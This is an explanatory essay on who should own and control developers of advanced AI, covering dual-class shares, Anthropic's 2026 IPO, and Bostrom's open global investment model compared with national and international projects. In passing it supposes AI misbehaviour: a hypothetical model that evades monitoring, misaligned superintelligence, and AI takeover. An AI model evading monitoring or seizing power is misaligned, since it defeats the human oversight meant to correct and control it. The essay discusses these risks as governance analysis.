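# Investor-owned, heavily regulated companies as a way to govern the development of advanced AI

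## Who could own and control the developers of advanced AI

A small number of companies, most of them American, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Writers on AI governance tend to assume that AGI would transform the economy and national security. If they are right, who owns these companies matters more than who owns a carmaker. Shareholders have a claim on profits that may be enormous, and whoever directs the company decides what it builds, how fast, and for whom.

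Since 2024, writers have proposed different owners for the developers of advanced AI. Some expect or want a national government to take charge, and others have looked to international bodies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed open global investment (OGI), in which investors would continue to own the developers and people anywhere in the world could buy in. The government's role could stay as it is today or grow into close, continuous oversight. All of these proposals rely on a few ideas from company law.

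### Shares, boards and votes

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It ordinarily gives its holder a claim on profits and a vote at shareholders' meetings. When the company pays a dividend, every share receives the same amount. If the company keeps the money instead, each share should become more valuable. The holder can also sell the share, which is easy if it trades on a stock exchange. Otherwise, the holder has to find a buyer privately and often needs the company's consent. A company's first sale of shares to the general public is its initial public offering (IPO).

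Shareholders control a company indirectly. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an independent trust the right to elect and remove a majority of its directors. The trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it would have to choose directors willing to do so.

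In the simplest kind of company, a tenth of the shares brings a tenth of the profits and a tenth of the votes. A company's charter can change this by creating classes of shares with different rights. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gives an example with three classes that have the same kind of claim on profits but carry one vote, ten votes and a thousand votes per share. Suppose a company issues a million one-vote shares and 1,001 thousand-vote shares, each with an equal claim on profits. The holders of the thousand-vote shares then have 1,001,000 votes against 1,000,000, so they can win every ordinary ballot while receiving about 0.1% of the profits.

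A charter can also remove one of the rights from a share entirely. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before an IPO, a single share held by the co-founders' own company carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Another class, mainly for business partners, carries a claim on profits but almost no votes. Members of the public buy one-vote shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, these together carry only 49.9% of the votes, so someone who bought all of them could still be outvoted. Other companies used similar structures earlier, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also names the New York Times as a model.

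Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Unlike a charity, such a company has owners and can pay them dividends. Anthropic's stated purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get, so two boards could reach opposite decisions and both claim to have complied. Bostrom observes that directors of ordinary American companies already have considerable latitude to consider things other than immediate profit, and that the public benefit form widens it.

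A government can have some control over a company without owning shares in it. The host government, that of the country where the company is legally based, can tax the company, forbid it to release a product or require it to vet its staff. Bostrom therefore treats ownership and government rules as the two halves of AGI governance. In the extreme case, a government can expropriate the owners, taking their property either openly or through a measure with the same effect, such as a confiscatory tax.

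### Five arrangements

Most specialist AI developers began as privately held companies. Founders, employees and invited investors hold the shares, which are not traded on an exchange, and the government applies much the same laws as it does to other firms. According to Bostrom, staying private lets a developer avoid the disclosures required of listed companies, which competitors can use, and spares its founders the risk of losing control to newcomers or having to fight off activist investors. He estimates that complying with stock market rules costs around $100 million a year for a firm worth hundreds of billions, which is a small sum for a company of that size. Outsiders can still invest indirectly by buying shares in a listed company that has invested in a developer, such as the Japanese investor SoftBank, but their stake is diluted and gives them no vote in the developer.

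A national state project takes its name from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The government funds and directs the project and keeps its work secret. Nobody can buy shares in it, and citizens can influence it only through their government. They had almost no influence over the original. Bostrom notes that even Harry Truman, the vice president, did not know of it until after President Roosevelt's death. An AI version could be milder. Under soft nationalisation, for instance, private owners keep their shares while the government extensively controls what the company does.

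CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, is a model for control by many governments instead of one. Its member states fund and run it together, and it built and operates the Large Hadron Collider. It produces scientific knowledge, so there are no profits to divide. In a "CERN for AGI", governments would pool money, computing power and researchers in a joint civilian project, which they could limit to Western allies or open to the whole world. Such a laboratory would not by itself stop others from building AGI. Bostrom notes that it could become the only developer if, and only if, the capable states also agreed to give up their own projects and prohibit private ones, and much the same is true of the other models.

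Intelsat also belonged to governments, but it was a business. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to own and manage a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members put in capital, paid for the service they used and earned a return, and their votes were weighted by usage. It was privatised in 2001. An "Intelsat for AGI" would let a country buy into the project and share the proceeds. A private person or a pension fund could not invest, at least under Intelsat's original form.

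In Bostrom's open global investment (OGI) model, one or more investor-owned companies develop AGI under enhanced regulation. Investors of any nationality may buy in, including individuals, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. The host government sets rules for safe development and gives assurances that it will not seize the business. Bostrom calls the version with a single leading company OGI-1 and the version with several OGI-N, and does not favor either.

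### The order in which the proposals appeared

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) describes him as a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team who had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He stressed that his main claim was a prediction, not a recommendation, but the chapter also makes many recommendations. He argued that no start-up could protect its models from Chinese espionage, and that a chief executive should not have sole command of what would amount to a weapon.

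Aschenbrenner's project was looser than the wartime comparison suggests, and he thought it need not involve literal nationalisation. He expected something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of the AI laboratories, the large cloud computing companies and the government, with Congress supplying trillions of dollars. He remarked that, compared with how governments handle nuclear weapons, his version would be privatised to an unprecedented degree. He also envisaged a close alliance of democracies developing the technology, and a wider group of countries receiving its peaceful benefits in exchange for giving up rival projects.

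The idea spread quickly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a project, reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The CERN comparison also had advocates. Bostrom cites *CERN for AI: The EU's Seat at the Table*, a 2024 report by Juijn and colleagues.

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (13 March 2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argued that both precedents, a bomb programme and a physics laboratory, fitted badly because AGI is a general-purpose technology that people will probably use mainly for commerce and less for war or science. Intelsat had at least shown that several countries could jointly build something of both commercial and strategic importance. They concluded only that Intelsat belonged on the list of models, and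 did not claim that it was clearly better than the other two or that a multilateral project was the right approach.

Bostrom's paper followed on 10 July 2025. The first version cites Aschenbrenner for the Manhattan model and MacAskill and Hadshar for the Intelsat model, and compares OGI with both and with CERN. Over thirteen months, the proposed owner had changed from one state, to a group of states with voting shares, to anyone who can buy shares through a brokerage account. A revised version appeared in August on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long discussed AI risk. In its preamble, Bostrom writes that many contributions to the subject call for a radically new structure, whereas his is "basically the status quo", or more exactly a model that the status quo imperfectly approximates. He too says he is not very confident in his proposal and offers it for comparison with others.

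### The money

Ownership is a practical question now because developers need so much capital that they keep taking on new owners. In 2025 Bostrom could still describe OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as private companies that raised what they needed from private investors. He expected that fewer investors would be able to provide enough money as requirements climbed into the hundreds of billions of dollars, though this had not yet decisively limited the companies.

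Anthropic went public sixteen months after his first version. Anthropic (2026) reported on 20 November that its IPO had brought in about $93.5 billion, and that it had sold another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies. Existing shareholders sold a small part of the stock, so the company received about $117.6 billion before costs. Together with the $65 billion private round it announced in May, that makes roughly $183 billion in six months.

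According to Aschenbrenner, as cited in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost 0.4% of US national output at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year at today's size of the economy. Anthropic raised more than that in a single month while giving up little of its ownership. The 980 million shares in the basic offering came to about 5.8% of its equity, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

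The November proceeds would cover roughly 13% of the company's commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure, which Anews puts at about $895.4 billion, with some $70 billion due within twelve months. So far, the company has spent much less, with nearly $9 billion going to infrastructure and computing power in the first half of 2026 and about $5 billion in the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). If the two sets of figures cover the same kinds of spending, meeting the payments due over the coming year would mean spending at about three and a half times the third quarter's rate. Revenue is growing fast, reaching $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and may cover part of the commitments, but lenders and new shareholders would have to cover the rest.

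OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has so far raised its money without listing its shares. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026), with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. These three companies together invested about as much as Anthropic raised in November from public investors and seven corporate partners. In September, OpenAI hoped to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Deutscher (2026) reported a first instalment in early November in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. By 1 December, OpenAI was still looking for buyers for a smaller round of up to $20 billion, according to *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (Exame, 2026), a Brazilian article based on Financial Times reporting. Its operating loss in the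 latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. Exame adds that OpenAI also plans to borrow and has postponed its IPO from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

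## Bostrom's proposal for open global investment

Bostrom treats open global investment (OGI) as an "ideal type", Max Weber's term for a pure form that real cases only approximate. An AI developer can therefore be closer to the model or further from it, and selling shares to the public is not enough to make it an example. Bostrom gives three reasons to move closer. Company law and property rights already exist, and may prove more reliable than an institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to protect the company. The people now in power might also agree to it, even if AGI arrives soon. He thinks the model is useful even if nobody moves closer to it, because it gives people a reason to resist moves away from it, above all nationalisation.

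### The provisions of AGI Corp

Bostrom explains the full version of the model through an imaginary American company, AGI Corp, which is to become the leading developer. His first draft lists twelve provisions, which reappear in the August 2025 revision. That revision was still the current text in May 2026.

AGI Corp's shares trade on a stock exchange, and it may be an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation. If it has not yet held an IPO, it arranges the offering so that ownership is widely spread from the start.

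Bostrom knows that some developers would dislike listing on a stock exchange. He asks how a company would explain to stock market analysts that it had given up billions of dollars because it saw a 40% chance that its models were conscious. Investors whom the founders had chosen for their views might accept that decision more easily. As a compromise, a listed holding company or fund could own a large block of the developer's shares while the developer stayed private. The developer could also list abroad, for example in London or Singapore, or in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimize regulation and disclosure. That last choice would make the company somewhat less open, though he elsewhere counts openness as an advantage of a company over a secret state project.

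Bostrom wants AGI Corp to encourage foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rival powers, to buy shares, perhaps up to a high limit such as 20% for any one country. He hopes that rivals with a stake would feel less need to race.

Two provisions help AGI Corp take and keep the lead. First, friendly governments could give it subsidies, tax breaks and exemptions from regulation, and hold back its competitors, for instance by restricting their access to advanced chips. Second, AGI Corp could buy those competitors. Official backing might let it raise the money cheaply, and the US government could agree not to enforce antitrust law, which normally prevents a company from buying its way to a monopoly. Neither provision applies when there are several leading companies.

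The company's charter would provide for stronger internal governance than is usual at large American companies. Bostrom's examples are modest changes to the board, which could meet more often and have resources for internal oversight. He does not name any decision that the charter would prevent the directors from making.

He would also like charities and other independent bodies that work to benefit humanity to own a significant part of the company. Some might own shares before the IPO, and others could buy them afterwards. He doesn't put a figure on "significant", and the charities' influence would depend on which class of shares they held.

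AGI Corp would remain subject to the law of its host country. The US government could halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety and security standards. The remaining provisions use legal devices, repeated public promises and data centres spread over several countries to protect shareholders' investments from seizure.

### Profits and votes in the three share classes

The provision on share classes does the most to determine who would control AGI Corp. Bostrom gives the votes per share but not the number of shares in each class. For illustration, suppose the company issues 1 billion A shares, 100 million B shares and 1 million C shares, each with the same claim on profits.

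| Class | Shares (millions) | Votes per share | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | 90.8% | 33.3% |
| B | 100 | 10 | 9.1% | 33.3% |
| C | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 33.3% |

The owners of the A shares receive nearly all the profits, but the other shareholders could outvote them even if all the A shareholders voted together. The C shares and slightly more than half of the B shares are enough for a majority. Together, these make up about 51 million of the 1,101 million shares and receive 4.6% of the profits.

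In Bostrom's illustration, anyone in the world might be able to buy A shares, while only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy B and C shares. The company could allocate C shares to its founders and other key parties. He also suggests the United States could offer other countries the right to buy C shares in return for help with export controls on chips. People in countries outside the framework could therefore receive much of the profits but be unable to outvote the other shareholders. Bostrom says both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread. Whether they are depends heavily on numbers he leaves open. If AGI Corp issued 10 million C shares instead of 1 million, their owners would have 83% of the votes and 0.9% of the profits.

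The 20% ceiling has a similar gap, because Bostrom does not specify whether it applies to shares or to votes. In the example, 20% of all shares is about 220 million. If one country's investors bought only A shares up to that limit, they would have 7.3% of the votes. If they bought every B and C share and made up the rest with A shares, they would have 70.6%. A ceiling on votes alone would prevent this, but it would let one country's investors buy 600 million A shares and collect 54% of the profits. The charter would have to limit both shares and votes to prevent both outcomes. Bostrom also mentions the ceiling only for foreign buyers, which suggests that Americans could own as much as they liked.

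### What each party could do

The company decides which products to develop and who may buy them, at what price and on what conditions. Bostrom expects profit to weigh heavily in these decisions. He also expects shareholders' other interests to count for more than they do in most companies, because AGI would change the world the shareholders live in. A pension fund, for example, might not want a product that raised its dividends but put most of its members out of work.

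The host government can forbid a line of development or the sale of a product, and can require precautions against espionage. It can also help the company by buying its stock, lowering its taxes or hindering its competitors. In the fully realised model, the government would give up some powers it now has. For example, it could commit not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

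Bostrom lists six ways for other governments to exert influence:

- They can buy shares, which carry votes as well as profits.
- They can regulate AI products at home and exclude a company that does not comply.
- If the company is a public benefit corporation, they can sue it in American courts for neglecting its stated purpose.
- They can put diplomatic and economic pressure on Washington.
- They can invoke any international agreements that cover the company.
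- As a last resort, they can seize data centres on their own territory if the United States breaks its promises.

These powers differ greatly in strength. A medium-sized country can keep a product out of its own market, but doing so does not protect it from an accident or an attack that begins in an American data centre. A lawsuit over the company's purpose would be difficult because the law does not fix how much weight that purpose should have. Countries that host the company's data centres have real leverage, but the company chooses which countries those are.

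Citizens can vote, lobby and protest. They can refuse to buy from the company or to work for it, and they can damage its reputation. Under OGI they can also buy shares. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, but replies that they would probably have even less over an American state project or a privately held company. Governments, religious organisations and charities could also buy shares on behalf of people who cannot afford them and let those people decide how to vote the shares.

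### The two veto points

When commenters asked what could be done about a dangerous step under OGI, Bostrom answered that the model has two potential veto points. The company can decide not to develop or release a system that it considers too risky, and the host government can stop a company that wants to go ahead. In a national state project, only the government has to approve.

The value of the company's veto depends on how often the company would refuse steps that the government had approved. Suppose a government would approve half of all dangerous steps, so that a state project would take half of them. If a company refused half of the approved steps, only a quarter of all dangerous steps would go ahead under OGI. If it refused one in ten, 45% would go ahead, barely fewer than under a state project. This assumes that a government would judge the risks equally well whether it regulated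 the project or ran it. A regulator with no project of its own to defend might be stricter, or it might know less.

Open global investment would bring no improvement in some cases. For example, AGI Corp might have a new model that could greatly speed up its research, but tests suggest that the model sometimes evades monitoring. The government believes that a rival state is six months behind and wants the model for cyber defence, and the company expects large revenues from it. Both want to proceed, so neither uses its veto. Dissenting shareholders would need a majority of the votes, and foreign governments could do little beyond protecting their own markets and complaining to Washington. The remaining check is publicity, because a listed company has to disclose more than a secret laboratory does, and its employees can resign and speak to the press.

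Agreement of this kind may be common because the company and the government depend on each other. In the one-company version, AGI Corp owes its position to government subsidies, chip restrictions and a waiver of antitrust law, so it could lose a great deal by refusing. The government in turn would collect taxes on the company's profits and might own some of its stock. When there are several companies, Bostrom notes that if one forgoes a profitable but harmful product, another may supply it. Each company can then veto only its own conduct, although the government can still stop every developer under its jurisdiction.

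The pace of development could bring the company and the government even closer together. Bostrom argues that ordinary regulation would be far too slow if AI systems quickly advanced from human level to well beyond it. He compares the situation to a military campaign, which commanders in the field have to run by judgement because nobody can write rules for it in advance. He proposes involving the government directly through regular meetings with a task force of experts and senior officials, government representatives within the company, or a permanent oversight board. These measures would let officials learn about a dangerous step in time to stop it. But over months of joint work, officials and executives could also come to see the risks in the same way, and having two vetoes would then add little protection over having one.

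The second veto looks most valuable if someone tries to seize power. A company that planned to use AGI for a coup would have to get past the government, and a government with the same plan would need to secure the company's cooperation or take it over first. Bostrom claims only that the two vetoes "might have some advantage" here, and calls the issue complicated.

### One company or several

The present situation is closer to OGI-N, with several developers, than to OGI-1. Bostrom argues that whether this is desirable depends on what kind of technology AGI turns out to be. If it resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. Investors who worried about backing the wrong company could buy shares in all of them.

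The argument for a single company starts from the risk of misaligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people that pursues goals its developers did not intend. At some point the leading developer may need to pause for months to test safeguards. If a less careful competitor is two months behind, a six-month pause would give up the lead, so the careful developer may decide against it. A company with no close competitor could pause without losing its lead. To create such a company, the United States could require a licence to develop AGI and grant one only to AGI Corp, or force the existing developers to merge. It could also press other countries to ban rival projects or use its influence over the supply of chips against them. Unless that pressure worked, AGI Corp could pause only for as long as its lead over foreign developers allowed.

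The same feature that makes a pause possible also makes the company dangerous. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that the first project to build AGI determines what happens next in the world. That project could choose whether to hand power back to others. Under OGI-1, the board of AGI Corp could end up with that choice, and in the share example above, the owners of less than 5% of the capital could have elected the board.

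Others who have compared one project with several have not reached a firm answer either. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* judges that centralising development is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It recommends working on good versions of both arrangements instead of pushing for either. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, grants that several developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

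Bostrom stays neutral because OGI is compatible with both views of AGI. A government that wants competition can leave the companies alone, and one that wants a single developer has roughly the same means of suppressing the others as it would under a state project. His neutrality has a drawback, however, because several of the advantages he claims for OGI apply to only one version. OGI-N is close to the status quo and quick to set up, but it does little to help a developer that needs to pause. OGI-1 makes a pause easier, but the government would have to choose one company and shut down or merge the others, whose owners and staff are among the people Bostrom hopes to win over.

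### Compared with a national state project

Funding is OGI's clearest advantage over a Manhattan-style project. The state would not need to pay for development, because private investors and existing public funds, such as pension funds, could supply the money. Aschenbrenner's project would have relied on Congress for trillions of dollars, whereas Anthropic has already raised large sums from investors.

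The second advantage is that the companies' present leaders, staff and investors would find OGI acceptable. Nationalisation would take their companies away, and a state project with superior resources could drive them out of business. Under OGI they would keep their shares, which would probably rise in value. Bostrom adds that wide ownership would win over other influential people in the United States and abroad.

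One commenter on LessWrong doubted that these two advantages would survive strict regulation. He suggested that governments prohibit AI companies from earning money in harmful ways and pay them for socially useful work instead. Bostrom answered that this was fully consistent with OGI. The commenter agreed that it was literally consistent, but pointed out that such a policy would require a lot of public money and displease the incumbents, so Bostrom could no longer count cheapness and acceptability in OGI's favour. Bostrom replied that OGI would allow governments to spend money but not require them to. He also thought incumbents would rather have the government as an investor than lose their companies to it. That is probably right, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. A company that may not sell its most profitable products will attract less capital, so the stricter the rules, the more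 of the cost may fall on the state.

Others object that OGI would reward incumbents, which is what makes it acceptable to them. In the discussion beneath Bostrom's paper, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, recalls declining an invitation to invest in Anthropic when the company was worth $1 billion, because he did not want to add to the risk of human extinction. He thinks founders and early investors have increased that risk, and that OGI would legitimise an enormous reward for them. Bostrom answers that they invested time and money under the existing rules, which creates a presumption against confiscating the proceeds afterwards. He would allow higher taxes on the largest fortunes, for instance an extra 10 percentage points on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, but he considers rates approaching 100% to be expropriation and incompatible with OGI.

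On the concentration of power, Bostrom argues that a company operates within civil society, where courts, journalists and investors can observe it, while the security services would run a state project largely out of sight. AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and much of the military. A government that directly controlled all of this would need the cooperation of far fewer people than governments do now, which could make a coup easier. He also calculates that offering shares to investors worldwide would spread profits and influence more evenly than a project owned only by Americans.

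Company executives can abuse their power too. A commenter accused xAI of biasing its Grok chatbot towards the Republican Party, and worried that the builders of a superintelligence might make it serve them at the expense of everyone else, including the other shareholders. Bostrom replied that officials, university heads and directors of charities also misuse their positions, so the objection counts against OGI only if companies are worse. He doubted that academic research on corruption could settle whether they are. The answer might depend on how far one trusts the particular people likely to lead the companies, compared with those likely to run a government programme.

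A more favourable version of the state project would be closer to OGI. Aschenbrenner expected a joint venture with the AI companies, in which private partners might also be able to refuse to cooperate. Bostrom allows OGI to include a public-private partnership or another form of soft nationalisation. A government-directed joint venture and a softly nationalised AGI Corp could therefore look much alike, differing mainly in who could own the shares.

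*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) compares the models in a table based partly on Bostrom's opinions and partly on the compilers' judgement. The table rates OGI above a Manhattan-style project on acceptability to incumbents, on funding and on speed, since OGI could start within months instead of years. It rates the state project higher on enforcing safety standards and protecting its technology from theft. It also rates the concentration of power under OGI-1 as "low", which seems generous for a model in which one company might hold the only licence to develop AGI.

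### Stated limits

Bostrom intends OGI for the period between now and full superintelligence. He finds it hard to imagine what good government would look like after that, when people might share the world with many kinds of digital minds. He hopes that by then the needs of the situation will be clearer and leaders will have superintelligent advisers to guide further reform. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that reform would still be possible, because an AGI company could by then be the most powerful organisation in history, able to protect its own structure and its owners' interests. The temporary arrangement would then become permanent. OGI has no expiry date, and its strong protections for shareholders would make the problem worse, because any later reform that reduced their control might break the promises that had persuaded them to invest.

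Bostrom does not hold strongly to his model. He told one commenter that new arguments or changes in the world could easily lead him to favour another approach, and that he expected people to have to feel their way step by step. *An international project to develop AGI*, from Forethought, which had published the Intelsat proposal, instead calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, though without confidence. Its main reservations are that the arrangement would be very unusual, that decisions might be worse and more bureaucratic, and that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

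### The objection that AGI should not be built

Bostrom compares ways of developing AGI and does not discuss whether anyone should develop it. Some of his readers on LessWrong thought this left out the most important option. One, Haiku, wrote that he did not expect his family to survive any known plan for a world with AGI. He would refuse a bet on AGI even at 99 to 1 odds that humanity would flourish, because extinction is permanent and nobody has asked the public to accept the risk. He also believed a halt was achievable. He argued that campaigners had already won the support of dozens of British parliamentarians, whereas nobody had shown that a superintelligence could be aligned even in principle.

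Bostrom agreed that OGI would presumably be the wrong model for someone who wants to stop AGI completely, but he did not share the premise. He thought developers were more likely to succeed in aligning AI than governments were to shut it down. He also argued that the commenter and his family could expect to live longer with AGI than without it, even if the chance of success were quite small, because aligned AGI might extend their lives enormously.

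He later worked this argument out in full. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison of AGI with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Refusing the operation is dangerous too, and about 170,000 people die every day as things are. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *x*, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy when

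(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. Discounting also lowers the limit. In some of his later models, Bostrom uses a discount rate of 3% a year, so each year of life counts for about 3% less than the one before. With the original figures and constant death rates, that rate reduces the limit from 97% to roughly 44%. The later models also allow for waiting while safety research continues. In those models, the best course is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, although delays of several years can be best when the initial risk is high.

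These figures count only people alive now. Many who fear extinction are more concerned about the loss of every future generation, and Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work. In his preamble to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that finding the best date all things considered would require weighing other important factors. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A longer average life also doesn't answer Haiku's point about consent. A healthy 25-year-old would run the same risk as a dying patient with much less to gain in the near term, and neither would have agreed to it.

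A member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting development, challenged Bostrom on a narrower point. Bostrom had said that all the governance models face the danger of an AI system trying to take over the world. The team member replied that his group's plan deals with this danger directly, because governments would build the means to switch off AI development and use them before superintelligence existed. He thought that at least every state with nuclear weapons would have a veto.

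Another commenter asked whether OGI would do harm if alignment proved intractable and the world needed a long pause, and assumed that it would. That assumption is reasonable because Bostrom wants influential people everywhere to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation, and those people would also lose money if governments stopped AGI for decades. The host government keeps the legal power to halt development until the company meets safety standards, but Bostrom leaves open whether an indefinite ban would break the government's promise to respect shareholders' property.

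## How widely the profits and votes would spread

Shareholders, who would lose from a halt, would collect the profits if AGI succeeded. Bostrom argues that OGI would spread those profits, and influence over the technology, more evenly across the world than a US government project would. This is surprising because a government can pay every citizen the same amount, while half of humanity has almost no wealth with which to buy shares. He supports the claim by comparing Gini coefficients.

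### The three coefficients

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. To calculate it, line people up from poorest to richest and plot the part of the total that the poorest 10% hold, then the poorest 20%, and so on. The result is called the Lorenz curve. Under perfect equality it is a straight diagonal with an area of ½ beneath it. Inequality makes the curve sag and the area shrink. If *B* is the area under the curve, the coefficient is

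*G* = 1 − 2*B*.

Bostrom starts with personal wealth worldwide, for which Credit Suisse published a Gini coefficient of 0.889 in 2022. Shares are more concentrated than wealth in general. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of all wealth. Standard databases have no worldwide figure for the concentration of share ownership, so he estimates a slightly higher coefficient than for wealth, perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

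For the state project, he supposes that all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population, so the Lorenz curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area beneath it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1:

*B* = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, so *G* = 1 − 0.042 = 0.958.

Bostrom rounds this to 0.96 and concludes that nationalisation looks more unequal than open investment. The wealth figure covers only adults, while the American figure covers everyone, but the mismatch is too small to matter.

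### A check against newer wealth data

UBS has since taken over Credit Suisse and continued its annual wealth study. The *Global Wealth Report 2026* (UBS, 2026) covers 56 markets at the end of 2025 and divides their adults into four wealth bands.

| Wealth per adult | Part of adults | Part of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 41.1% | 0.6% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.1% | 12.2% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 15.3% | 38.8% |
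| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 48.4% |

Another chart in the same publication swaps the percentages of adults in the two lowest bands, which makes no difference here. If everyone within a band owned the same amount, the coefficient would be 0.82. People within a band do differ, so the true figure is higher, but the most unequal distribution that fits the table gives about 0.88. This upper figure leaves out people whose debts exceed their assets.

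Bostrom's figure of 0.889 is therefore slightly above the possible range for these 56 markets. They contain about 3.8 billion adults and over 92% of the world's wealth, so well over a billion other adults share less than 8%. Including those adults would probably raise the coefficient, so 0.89 is plausible for the whole world, though perhaps slightly high.

Other figures are similar. Roberts, in *1.2% of adults have 47.8% of the world's wealth*, reports from the 2022 Credit Suisse edition that the poorest 53.2% of adults held 1.1% of the total. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth own three-quarters of all wealth and the poorer half own 2%. If world wealth is a little more equal than Bostrom assumed, his argument is stronger. Its weaker points are the estimate for shares and the assumption that a state project would give foreigners nothing.

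### If the state project gave some of its gains away

Suppose instead that the United States gave a fraction *s* of the project's benefits to the rest of the world, divided equally, and split the remainder equally among Americans. This calculation is not Bostrom's. The Lorenz curve now rises in a straight line to *s* over the first 95.8% of people, then in a steeper line to 1. Twice the area beneath it is

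0.958*s* + 0.042(1 + *s*) = 0.042 + *s*,

and so *G* = 1 − 0.042 − *s*. To match Bostrom's range for shares, *s* would have to be between 3.8% and 5.8%. A state project that gave away roughly a twentieth of its benefits would be no more unequal than open investment by his own measure.

Individuals can receive different amounts even when the coefficients match. If the project made $1 trillion a year and gave 5% of it to foreigners, each American would receive about $2,800 and each foreigner about $6.50. The poorest half of humanity would still receive 2.6% of the total, compared with 2% if ownership were distributed like wealth in the World Inequality Lab's figures, and probably less if it were distributed like existing shareholdings.

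A government might not be willing to give away a twentieth of the proceeds. The World Inequality Lab estimates that about 1% of global output flows each year from poorer to richer countries as net income on investments, about three times as much as development aid. Aid is therefore around a third of 1% of global output. If a US government shared the proceeds of AGI at a similar rate, it would lower the coefficient by about 0.003. To match open investment, it would have to share more than ten times as much, just after taking control of the technology to secure a national advantage.

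The assumption that Americans would share equally among themselves favours the state project, and Bostrom calls it optimistic. When only a fraction *p* of the world's people hold anything, and the coefficient among those holders is *g*, the coefficient for the whole world is

*G* = 1 − *p*(1 − *g*).

UBS's latest wealth coefficient for the United States is 0.77, according to The Insider. If Americans shared the project's benefits as unequally as they share wealth, the world coefficient would be 1 − 0.042 × 0.23, or about 0.99.

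The same formula raises doubts about the estimate for shares. If inequality among the world's shareholders were also 0.77, a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 would require 35% to 43% of humanity to own shares, directly or through pension and state funds. If fewer than about 18% owned any, open investment would be more unequal than the state project in Bostrom's example. Inequality among shareholders could well be higher than 0.77, because they include both billionaires and people with a few hundred dollars in a pension fund. If it were 0.85, open investment would be more unequal than the state project unless at least 28% of humanity owned shares. Without a count of the world's indirect shareholders, we can't be confident which arrangement has the lower coefficient.

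The number of possible investors is growing. Fortune (2026), citing the UBS study, reports that the proportion of adults with less than $10,000 has fallen from nearly 75% in 2000 to just over 41%. Many of those who have risen above that line could afford a few shares, but such small holdings would not change the distribution much.

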